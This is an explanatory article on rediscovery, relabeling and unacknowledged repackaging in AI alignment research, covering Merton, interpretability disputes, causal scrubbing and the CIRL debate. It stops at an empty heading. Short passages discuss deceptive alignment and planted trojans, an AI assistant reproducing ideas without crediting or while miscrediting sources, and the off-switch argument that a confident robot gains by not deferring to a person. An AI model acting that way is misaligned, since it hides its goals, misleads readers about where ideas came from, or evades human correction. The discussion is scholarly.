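# Detecting rediscovery and unacknowledged repackaging in AI-assisted safety research

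## What counts as rediscovery, relabeling and repackaging

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep very capable systems from causing harm. The field is young and borrows from machine learning, control theory, economics and philosophy. People inside and outside it complain that its researchers reinvent ideas that already exist in other fields under other names. AI research assistants, which search literature, draft text, propose ideas or run experiments for a researcher, could make this worse because they can reword old ideas faster than anyone can check them. They could also help prevent it because they can search far more of the old literature than a person can read. Assessing the evidence requires clearly defined terms, because someone who repeats an idea honestly and someone who steals it can produce exactly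 the same text.

### Knowing and crediting

*Rediscovery* is reaching an existing result without knowing of the earlier work. *Relabeling* is giving an existing idea a new name, with or without credit to its source. *Unacknowledged repackaging* is presenting an existing idea as new without crediting its source, whatever the author knew or intended. The terms overlap because the first depends on what the author knew, the second only on the name, and the third on what the author credits.

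An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose a robotics group publishes a training method called "committee stopping" in 2015. The group trains five copies of a robot's controller from different random starting points. Whenever the five disagree about the next action, the robot halts and asks a person, and the group adds the person's answer to the training data. In 2026 an alignment researcher proposes the same procedure for AI agents built on language models and calls it "dissent-gated oversight".

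| | The 2026 paper credits the 2015 paper | The 2026 paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The researcher knew the 2015 paper** | Relabeling with credit | Relabeling and unacknowledged repackaging |
| **The researcher did not know it** | Rediscovery, later acknowledged; also relabeling if the new name stays | Rediscovery, relabeling and unacknowledged repackaging |

Relabeling with credit is mostly harmless, but someone who searches for "dissent-gated oversight" will miss eleven years of work on committee stopping. A researcher can also credit earlier work without having known about it. This can happen when the researcher has the idea independently and a colleague or reviewer points to the 2015 paper before publication, or when an AI assistant inserts the right reference and the researcher never opens it.

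The two cases without credit are troublesome because a reader cannot tell them apart from the two papers alone. Comparing the papers is enough to show repackaging, but showing theft requires evidence of what the researcher had read. Even with a citation, the reader will still take the method for new if the 2026 paper lists the 2015 paper among thirty works on robot safety and never mentions that the method is the same.

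### Merton on multiple discovery

Repetition of this kind is much older than alignment research. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), uses the word "multiples" for discoveries that scientists make independently of one another, whether at the same time or years apart. In Merton's account, rediscovery happens when a scientist publishes a finding, nobody notices, and somebody else has to make it again before it becomes part of the science.

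Merton held that discoveries are normally made more than once. He put this most strongly in a 1961 paper, quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which says that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have happened once. On this view, a discovery made only once needs a special explanation.

The evidence included lists of cases, such as the roughly 150 that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases closely. Merton also cited findings by the chemist Henry Cavendish that remained unknown after his death until others made them again. Finally, he pointed out that scientists hurry to publish as if someone else were about to make the same discovery. A discovery that seems to have been made only once may therefore be one that others would have made if the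 first scientist had not published it. The historian John Hedley Brooke counted this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Merton's favorite example was the hypothesis itself, which Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all stated. After a century and a half, it seemed condemned to "repetition without extension".

The charge of relabeling has a history too. Gaetano Mosca accused Vilfredo Pareto of taking his theory of the "political class" and renaming it the "elite". Freud complained that Alfred Adler had borrowed ideas and changed their names. Pitirim Sorokin accused fellow sociologists of using new terms to make old concepts look original. Merton collected these disputes without trying to settle them, but he recorded Mosca's view that they are so hard to settle because, in the social sciences, the concept matters more than the form and anyone can repeat a concept "by changing words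 around".

Scientists seem to have grown calmer about parallel discoveries. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) reported bitter priority disputes in 92% of the multiples from before 1700 in the sample of 264, and in 33% of those from 1900 to 1950. He suggested that scientists in crowded fields had learned to expect parallel discoveries and no longer assumed that a rival had borrowed.

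Merton also argued that duplication can be useful. Several versions of a discovery are more likely than one to reach the people who need it, and independent agreement helps confirm it. A funder who allows only one team to work on a hard problem may end up with no solution. But agreement confirms a result only if the second discoverer worked independently, so a paraphrase of the 2015 robotics paper would add nothing to the case for committee stopping.

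Lists of cases prove that people independently make the same discovery, but Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that they can't show how often, because nobody compiled the discoveries that occurred only once. Clancy reviews studies that do allow a rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If the average project was half finished, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where a shared databank records nearly every solved protein, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 involved independent discovery by more than one team. For US patents the figure was about 0.02%. If the chance of rediscovery were a constant 2 to 3% a year, an idea that its first discoverer dropped would have a 54 to 67% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years.

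These figures are evidence against calling multiple discovery "normal" for the average paper. Clancy thinks multiples are relatively common among ideas that everyone can see will be big, which are the ideas Merton and the list-makers mostly looked at. The figures also count near-simultaneous discovery, while the complaint about alignment is mainly about old work. There is no good estimate of how often old work is rediscovered, since most people stop trying to discover a result once they come across it in print.

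Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton on more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which for a given paper is

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only its references. A high value means that later authors cite the paper in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues treated papers that displace the same most-cited reference as versions of one discovery. By this rule Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 made the same discovery, since each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Among 12,564 highly cited and disruptive papers, multiples followed a long-tailed distribution. That contradicts the Poisson model that Merton's theory had used, in which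 repeat discoveries are independent events with a steady average rate. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples, as Merton said.

It would be a mistake to rely on this result, because two papers can displace the same predecessor with quite different ideas. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects every version of the index on the grounds that citation patterns cannot reveal a breakthrough. Merton's weaker claim, that independent repetition is ordinary in science and no sign of misconduct, does not depend on this result.

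### New relative to what

A *novelty check* is any procedure that compares a proposed idea with earlier work and judges whether it is new. No check can cover everything ever written, so each one uses a limited *reference pool* of earlier papers. "New" therefore means that the pool contains no *prior art*, which is earlier work containing all or part of the idea. Dissent-gated oversight may well pass a check against the alignment literature alone, but it fails if the pool also includes robotics papers.

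Real literatures become disconnected in the same way. Clancy describes a study that tracked technical words when they first appeared in evolutionary medicine. These words usually referred to ideas that already had names in other disciplines. The disconnect was starker in mathematics during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent twenty years asking colleagues in the United States about one problem before he learned, around 1990, that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

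Access to earlier work does not by itself prevent overlap. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, then began publishing them after 18 months. By Clancy's account, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%, so most of the overlap must have had a cause other than secrecy.

Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, recalled in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (2004) that one stated goal of the index was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. He often found duplicates by looking for papers with references in common. This works well within one literature, but an alignment paper that cites only other alignment papers may share no references with a robotics paper on the same idea, and few technical terms if the idea has been renamed.

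The parts of an idea can also differ in age. In the example, the stopping rule dates from 2015, but its use on language-model agents might be new, and so might an experiment that measures whether it catches an agent hiding its mistakes. "This is just committee stopping" would be a fair comment on the mechanism but not on the experiment. A useful verdict on novelty therefore specifies which part is new or old, and relative to which pool.

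### Where alignment work appears

Alignment researchers publish in several places, and the amount of checking varies a good deal.

- **arXiv** is a free server where researchers post papers, often before or without peer review. Moderators check that a submission fits its subject category and looks like scholarly work. They do not referee it.
- **Machine learning conferences** such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR send each paper to several reviewers, who judge its originality along with its soundness. The reviewers work to short deadlines and rely on what they know or can quickly find.
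- **AI companies** post research on their own sites after whatever internal review they choose, and sometimes invite outside comments.
- **LessWrong**, a public discussion forum, is open to anyone, though moderators screen newcomers. Readers vote and comment after a post is up.
- **The Alignment Forum**, a smaller companion site, restricts direct posting to approved members and shares its posts with LessWrong.

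On forums, readers usually point out earlier work only after a post is published. The author can add the credit the same day, which turns unacknowledged repackaging into acknowledged rediscovery. Because research is spread across venues, a careful check also has to cover more sources. A conference author who searches only peer-reviewed papers can repackage a forum post as easily as a forum author can repackage a journal article.

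### Recall from training and retrieval

A language model can add to the confusion because of how it learns. During training, software has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce its errors. If that text includes the 2015 paper, along with lecture notes and blog posts that explain committee stopping, the model can learn to describe the method. But training does not attach a record of the source to the method. The title and the authors' names are just more text, which the model may or may not have learned to produce when it describes the method. Many of the blog posts may never have mentioned the authors.

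When a researcher asks for ways to keep an agent under human control, a model may propose running five copies of the agent and halting if they disagree. It may describe this existing idea in new words and cite no source, or cite the wrong one.

With retrieval, by contrast, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine or a database of papers and adds the text of the results to the model's input. The answer can then cite a particular document, which the reader can open and compare. *Literature grounding* is the practice of making an AI system base its claims on such documents. It can still miss or misidentify the source of an idea. A query about "dissent-gated oversight" may not find a paper on "committee stopping", even if both terms describe the same idea. A model can also draw an idea from its training and cite a retrieved paper that only resembles it.

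People also recall ideas without remembering their source. Merton used *cryptomnesia*, a term he preferred to "unconscious plagiary", for mistaking a forgotten memory for a new idea. After the statistician W. Allen Wallis co-wrote a textbook that numbered its tables by page, a reader told him that a 1932 handbook had already done so. Wallis was almost certain that the handbook was in his own office. He could not recall looking inside it but conceded that he might have. The physiologist Otto Loewi published the basic idea behind his most famous experiment eighteen years before he ran it, then entirely forgot that he had done so.

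### Why intent is hard to apply

Plagiarism rules often consider state of mind. The US federal definition of research misconduct, for example, covers acts that a person commits intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Wallis could not have said with any confidence whether his own acts fit that description. With an AI assistant, the model's training data may have included the 2015 paper, while the researcher who signs the 2026 paper has never heard of it. Mohammad Hosseini, co-author of a commentary on the subject, says in Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* that users who skip their own background reading "may not be aware that the tool has plagiarized".

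Asking the model where an idea came from does not help much, because its explanation is more generated text and is not based on a log of its training. When the work is done by an *automated alignment researcher*, an AI agent that proposes and tests alignment methods with little human guidance, there may be no person who could have known about the earlier work or hidden it. Anyone can still check whether the paper credits its predecessor by reading both, so the definition of unacknowledged repackaging leaves out intent. Applying the term to a paper means that this credit is missing and does not accuse anyone of theft.

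## The case that alignment research often reinvents existing work

Complaints about reinvention in alignment are most specific in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. In a 2023 post on blind spots among safety researchers in this field, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, wrote that they had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms".

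Casper also criticized how these safety researchers treated existing literature. He had recently co-written a survey of interpretability methods with 21 subsections. Only one covered circuits, the approach many of the researchers favored, and their community's work made up a significant part of only four. Yet he had often heard them advise newcomers to start a project instead of focusing on the literature. Some of them called everything outside their own approach "traditional interpretability", which Casper took as mildly pejorative.

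### Interpretability and program synthesis

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover the algorithm a trained network runs. They guess an algorithm, then test whether the network's internal activity fits it. Casper thought the guessing was the hard part, and that computer scientists had studied it for decades in work on program synthesis, where software searches for a program that meets a specification, and program induction, where the software works from examples of inputs and outputs.

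In both these searches and the interpretability researcher's, the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. A language with 20 symbols allows about $10^{13}$ strings of ten symbols and about $10^{26}$ strings of twenty. As of 2023, textbooks described program synthesis as very hard to scale, and interpretability researchers had mostly explained small tasks that a person could program by hand. Casper expected such successes to reveal little about large models.

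The two problems differ in what counts as a right answer. Bubble sort and merge sort are different algorithms that return the same sorted list. Someone who needs a working program can use either one, but an interpretability researcher wants to know which of them the network runs, and can use its weights to help find out. Casper therefore added a third comparison, to translation between programming languages. Translation is difficult even between Python and Java, which are both made of discrete, readable symbols, and a network's weights are neither discrete nor readable.

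Casper identified a neglected literature here, which includes automatic methods for turning networks into decision trees or short programs. Casper did not point to a particular result that someone had published twice, so this is not rediscovery in the strict sense.

### Superposition and entanglement

The comparison with entanglement is closer. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition* is a proposed explanation, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons and stores $m$ features, with $m > n$. Feature $i$ has a strength $x_i$ and a direction $d_i$ of length 1, and the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i x_i d_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by computing

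$$d_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but $n$ dimensions allow only $n$ perpendicular directions. Three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, which makes each product $d_i \cdot d_j$ equal to −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the network can recover the right answer by setting negative readings to zero. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both strengths are wrong. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together.

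Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012. In a disentangled representation of chair pictures, one number might hold the chair's angle and another its color. In an entangled one, turning the chair changes many numbers. Researchers on either topic want to know why neurons don't correspond to concepts, and how to find or train a representation in which they do.

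But a network can be entangled even when it has enough neurons. If two neurons store the factors $a$ and $b$ as $a+b$ and $a-b$, each neuron responds to both factors, but half their sum is exactly $a$. These neurons are entangled and polysemantic, with no superposition. Casper's comparison is therefore strong for polysemanticity but weaker for superposition, which also requires a code to hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Casper's list includes precedents for that too. Thorpe wrote about such codes in 1989, and Arora and colleagues wrote in 2016 of "polysemous" words whose meanings lie in "superposition" within a single vector.

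Chris Olah and colleagues popularized the newer vocabulary among safety researchers in 2017 and 2020. Casper believed that they knew the entanglement literature but did not engage with it properly. If so, they relabeled existing ideas with little credit rather than rediscovering them. Casper found a later paper from the same circle much more thorough about earlier work. Another paper from that circle introduced the softmax linear unit, which makes neurons in a layer compete with one another. Casper objected that this was lateral inhibition, an old remedy for entanglement, and that the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012.

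Casper's remaining pairs are milder. A *trojan* is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, so that the model acts normally until it meets a trigger. *Deceptive alignment* is the feared case in which a model behaves well in training but has other goals and acts on them later. Casper considered detecting and fixing the two almost the same technical problem, except that nobody plants deceptive alignment. This difference matters for testing because a researcher who planted a trojan knows its trigger and can check whether a detector has found it. Casper added that many safety researchers already understood the connection.

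The last pair concerned "contrast consistent search", a 2022 method that trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a *probe*. The method uses no labels, only pairs of opposite statements whose probabilities should add up to one. Casper made two objections, describing them as nitpicks: "contrastive probing" would be a better name, and the paper had not engaged with the probing literature, which already included probes trained without labels.

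### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

The best-documented overlap came up in a comment under Casper's post, which had praised *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about a network's internals. The commenter pointed to closely related work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, who had applied the theory of *causal abstraction* to neural networks. This theory defines when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* dates an early version of their analysis to 2020.

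The basic operation is the *interchange intervention*, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running a model on a "base" input while setting some variables to the values they would have had on a different "source" input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention more generally as setting some of a model's variables to chosen values and leaving the equations for all the others unchanged.

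Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first adds the leading two and holds their sum in a certain group of neurons. On the base input 1, 2, 3 the network outputs 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6 the neurons should hold 9. The researcher copies their activity from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes to 9 + 3 = 12. Repeating this with random pairs of inputs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*,

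$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\left[\,L_s(b) = H_s(b)\,\right]$$

where $L_s(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $H_s(b)$ is what the hypothesis gives after the same swap.

In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues presented causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to measure how well an interpretation explains a behavior. To test the adding network, they would pick a source whose leading numbers have the same sum as the base, such as 0, 3, 8. The neurons should hold 3 for both inputs, so copying their activity from the source to the base should leave the output at 6. They would also replace activity that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activity from random inputs, which should not change the output either. They call such a swap *resampling ablation*.

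Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, called this "exactly the same idea" as the interchange intervention. Garriga-Alonso had helped to write both documents. The complete procedures still differ:

| | Geiger and colleagues' test | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| **Source inputs** | Any | For parts that matter, only inputs that leave the hypothesis's values unchanged |
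| **Swap in the hypothesis as well?** | Yes | No |
| **Comparison** | Network's output against the hypothesis's output, pair by pair | Network's average output before and after |
| **Structure of the network** | As it is | Split into a tree, with a separate copy of a part for each path through it |
| **Computing time for one test** | Grows in proportion to size | Can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis |

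These choices affect which explanations pass. A hypothesis that carries the entire input forward to the end always passes causal scrubbing, because it leaves nothing the researcher is allowed to swap. But causal scrubbing can reject some explanations that the other test accepts, because the tree lets it mix more inputs than the original network allows.

Causal scrubbing is therefore more than a new name for the Stanford method. The swap already existed, but the tree and the rule for choosing swaps distinguish causal scrubbing from the earlier method. Jenner and colleagues describe these two lines of work and a third as having developed mostly independently, so the shared part was rediscovered as well as renamed. Jenner thought the particular combinations of components were largely historical accidents and that researchers could just as well mix the components. They might have done so sooner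 if they had known of each other's work.

The Stanford group later restated causal scrubbing in its own terms in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which points out that resampling ablations are the group's own interchange interventions in which the base and source inputs agree on a high-level variable.

Casper's own concern about causal scrubbing was where the hypotheses come from. Some researchers had looked for them by removing every part of a network that a task did not seem to need. Casper regarded this as network compression, a field with an earlier result that cast doubt on the method. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues had taken networks with random, untrained weights and deleted the weights that hurt performance. The remaining subnetwork could perform the task, although the original network had never learned it. Finding a small part that works in isolation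 is therefore poor evidence that the full network uses it.

### How "mechanistic" came to name a community

The field's history helps explain such gaps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs, while the broad technical sense means any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense means any work by the self-described mechanistic community, and the broad cultural sense means all interpretability research. A linguist outside that community who trains a probe on a language model without testing cause and effect is doing mechanistic work in both broad senses but neither narrow one.

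Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work at OpenAI on networks that recognize images. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an answer and were then the main form of interpretability in computer vision. The approach was new in that field. In 2021 the project, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analyzing these models since at least 2016, had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and already used probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the newcomers' goals and methods "a direct continuation of the existing field".

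Mechanistic interpretability researchers and NLP researchers had little contact. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know the community was growing, and their absence from its forums may have looked like a lack of interest. Popular mechanistic guides often covered the language-model literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward, so newcomers who relied on them would miss earlier papers.

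Researchers could reintroduce old methods under new names without hiding anything. In a widely read guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited "activation patching" to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Two groups, including Atticus Geiger's, had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Geiger and colleagues treat activation patching as a form of interchange intervention, so the same basic technique has had at least three names.

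Newcomers who skipped the older papers also missed what earlier researchers had learned from their mistakes. NLP researchers had found that, in poorly designed experiments, many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and they had developed controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of the old criticisms also apply to recent mechanistic probes. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, complained in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations had overlooked about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

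Saphra and Wiegreffe write as members of the older community, and their evidence of frustration is mostly social media posts by its researchers. They still credit the newcomers with real discoveries. One concerns induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Earlier studies had described such components individually, and the mechanistic researchers then explained how pairs of them interact.

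NLP researchers also began to relabel their own work as mechanistic interpretability as that field attracted students and grant money. The two groups have since moved closer together, and Casper and Nanda both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### Chan's case for related-work sections

Academic papers usually have a related work section that describes what others have done and how the paper differs. In late 2022, Lawrence Chan, the first-named author of causal scrubbing, drafted an argument that research posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum should have one too. Most had a short one or none. Chan argued that without these sections, several people spend time deriving the same result, and readers struggle to tell which part of a post is the author's own.

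One of Chan's examples was Nanda's post on a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda worked out the network's algorithm but included no related-work section. Chan's other example was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth cited physics and statistics but left out similar work in machine learning, including representation learning, the study of how networks encode their data, and the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features. Both examples show missing references, but they don't establish that Nanda or Wentworth repeated somebody's result.

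Chan hoped that requiring related-work sections would make authors read enough to explain how their work differed from earlier work. Some researchers resisted because they felt this would force them to share credit with academics. Others thought the academic literature had nothing of value for them, either because their topics were unique or because academics were unreasonable. Chan now doubts that requiring these sections makes people read.

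### Why reinvention might be common

One commenter suggested that forums may reward original framing more than building on others' work, in reply to an essay by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on why alignment researchers do not "stack". The commenter thought people prefer to reinvent ideas and formalize their own methods because this is more fun and earns "more karma", the score from readers' votes. Forum authors can also publish work that ignores earlier research, which an academic could have rejected for that reason. The commenter thought the field could have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if people had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

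Soares had made a different argument, that alignment researchers showed little sign of "stacking", where quadrupling a skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. Each capable newcomer with a vision seemed to pursue a new direction, and if every such vision needed thirty years of study, adding more visionaries would not bring the solution closer. Soares blamed the size of the problem and the scarcity of people with useful intuitions, considered the pattern normal for a young field, and had tried without success to change it. The essay is weak evidence of reinvention, because people who pursue different directions are not duplicating each other. But it describes conditions in which reinvention could go unnoticed, since researchers who do not build on one another's work have less reason to learn what others have found.

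Casper suspected that a lack of benchmarks played a part. Researchers can get credit for better results on a benchmark even when their methods are old, so without one they have less reason to combine old techniques and test whether they work.

Distrust between alignment researchers and academics has also kept them apart. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes University of Montreal professor David Krueger as saying that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some researchers also opposed publication on principle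 because they feared their findings would help others build more dangerous AI.

Researchers who expect very capable AI soon feel they have less time to read and write papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Review inside companies does not necessarily replace peer review. A former OpenAI employee recalled that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was sound.

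Machine learning researchers of every kind now post preprints and complain about overworked referees, so speed and weak review alone cannot explain why alignment would be more prone to reinvention than neighboring fields. The small social world that Transformer describes is more specific to AI safety. Many of its researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, share friends and offices, and depend on a few funders with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these and also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. An author in this circle can get quick, careful comments from a dozen colleagues who have all read the same things.

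## Doubts about the charge, and what has been counted

Casper's post drew both praise and objections. One commenter agreed that safety researchers and academics used different words for related problems, but did not see why that was a fault. Groups in a healthy field often study the same topic in different terms. Different terms become a problem when a group is so isolated that its vocabulary confuses people or wastes their effort, and the commenter thought much of Casper's evidence was consistent with either situation. A convincing case would name a result that a safety researcher had presented as new and the earlier paper that contained it.

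The post was weak by that standard. Most of its pairs only shared a topic, and the clearest match, between causal scrubbing and the interchange intervention, came from a commenter. The commenter also pointed out that papers record only a fraction of what researchers tell each other, so an outsider can rarely trace where an idea came from. Many people publish on the same topic, but they do the same technical work much less often than critics tend to think.

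In another exchange under the post, a charge of this kind turned out to be narrower than it first appeared. The subject was finite factored sets, a framework from the alignment community for reasoning about cause and effect without choosing the variables in advance. One reader took a commenter to mean that academic work already contained the framework, but could not find it in the linked survey. The commenter then explained that hundreds of academics were pursuing the same question by a different route, and that someone who had not read them was unlikely to add much. That is a good reason to read the survey, but it isn't evidence that anyone had repeated a result.

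Complaints about missing citations are also poor evidence that alignment is unusual, because scientists in other fields make them too. Grant's *Citation amnesia* reports a survey of about 550 readers of The Scientist, a life sciences magazine, in which 72% said that later papers regularly or frequently failed to cite their work. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and a paper can fail to cite relevant earlier work without repeating it. Still, biologists have plenty of journals, referees and databases, and their complaints are much like Casper's. The sociologist James Evans told Grant that researchers in the most crowded areas would probably feel the most neglected.

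Casper, who posts as scasper, conceded some of this. He agreed that different vocabularies were not necessarily bad, but said that isolation usually was and that the difference in terms had confused and limited him personally. He added that the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks, while the safety community had not. When a commenter pointed out that mechanistic researchers already compared their work to reverse engineering compiled software, Casper answered that they had taken an analogy from that field but no methods. His argument about methods is better than the one about names, because anyone can check it by trying the older methods on the newer problems.

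### When a second derivation helps

Another commenter thought reinvention was often productive and pointed to the history of physics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mechanics makes the same predictions as Isaac Newton's, but it can be much easier to use. To describe a pendulum with Newton's laws, a student has to include the pull of the string. With Lagrange's method, the student writes down the kinetic energy minus the potential energy in terms of the angle $\theta$ alone,

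$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} m \ell^2 \dot\theta^2 + m g \ell \cos\theta$$

where $m$ is the mass, $\ell$ the length of the string and $g$ the strength of gravity. A standard recipe then gives the motion, $\ddot\theta = -(g/\ell)\sin\theta$, and the pull of the string never appears. Physicists later carried this way of working into quantum theory.

The general argument is that nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know, so a new formulation can be a shortcut to some of them. Someone who derives a result alone may also understand it better than someone who reads it. In a discussion of the same argument, one participant recalled an author's account of a yeshiva, a Jewish religious school, where everyone celebrated when a student arrived at an argument that an earlier writer had made. Matching an older writer was considered better.

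Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it is reliably good, and asked for an argument specific to superposition and entanglement. No one in the thread gave a detailed one. The physics examples also don't address credit, since a new formulation is just as useful when its author names the old one. Readers who know the earlier work also benefit from the reference, because it helps them decide whether the new version is worth reading.

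### Chan's change of mind

In 2026, Chan published second thoughts about what a rule requiring related-work sections can achieve. In his experience, authors who had to write such a section learned some researchers' names but rarely searched systematically. Since 2022 he has reviewed papers for machine learning conferences, where these sections are standard, and found that many of the sections flagrantly misrepresent the papers they cite or suggest that the author read only the abstract. Language models now let an author write the section with even less reading.

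Chan had also misjudged why junior researchers do not know the literature. He now thinks they often see its importance but have not learned how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it. No one can read every paper, and he thinks most researchers are right to spend most of their time on their own work. He expects teaching these skills and writing literature reviews to help more than another formal requirement would.

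Chan thinks people who dismissed AI safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. In his view, academic papers often contain useful ideas but rarely the exact answer a safety researcher needs. This is one experienced researcher's impression, and he does not list any dismissals he checked. But he had spent years urging safety researchers to read academic papers, so he had little reason to understate their value.

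### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Casper and Chan worried that the alignment community ignored outside work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, instead complained on Twitter that the LessWrong community had argued with his work at length without understanding it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, disputed this over several days.

The work was *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced in 2016. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. The robot has to learn them from what the person does. A companion paper applied the idea to an off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$, which the robot does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose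 the action and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

so the robot never loses by asking. If $U$ is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and asking is worth 5. Critics on LessWrong replied that this incentive disappears as the robot learns. A robot that is certain that $U$ is 2 gains nothing by asking, and if it thinks the person might wrongly refuse, it does better by not asking.

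Hadfield-Menell said people kept coming to his laboratory to persuade him that CIRL did not solve alignment, which he had never disputed. He meant it as a language for stating and comparing alignment problems. He thought they should have asked how to keep a robot suitably uncertain about its goals. He also complained that they had made strikingly little use of existing research on how to act optimally under partial observability, when the full state of the world can't be seen.

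Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had personally spent over 50 hours on it. He said most of the criticism was aimed at Russell, who had a far larger audience and, in Habryka's view, presented CIRL as much closer to a solution. Hadfield-Menell had never explained his own reading on the site.

Chan, who had worked with Hadfield-Menell's group, agreed with parts of both accounts. He guessed that the median commenter had not read the paper, or had read it only after hearing the case against it. But he also recalled conference reviewers who mistook related papers about the framework for proposals of an algorithm, and some researchers close to Hadfield-Menell had made a similar mistake. Rohin Shah, a colleague, had explained on the forum that CIRL was not a blueprint for an aligned system. Chan estimated that spending another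 25 hours using CIRL to analyze proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about might have substantially improved the conversation.

The forum did not ignore CIRL, and nobody renamed it or denied its authors credit. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that alignment researchers never look outside their own community. But the number of posts does not establish whether the people writing them understood the idea, and counting citations would not detect a misunderstanding. A better candidate for neglect came up in the same discussion. Michael Cohen said that LessWrong had shown almost no curiosity about an agent he had designed, for which he had a proof about avoiding human extinction. Habryka thought the paper was too dense for most readers.

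### A count of collaborations

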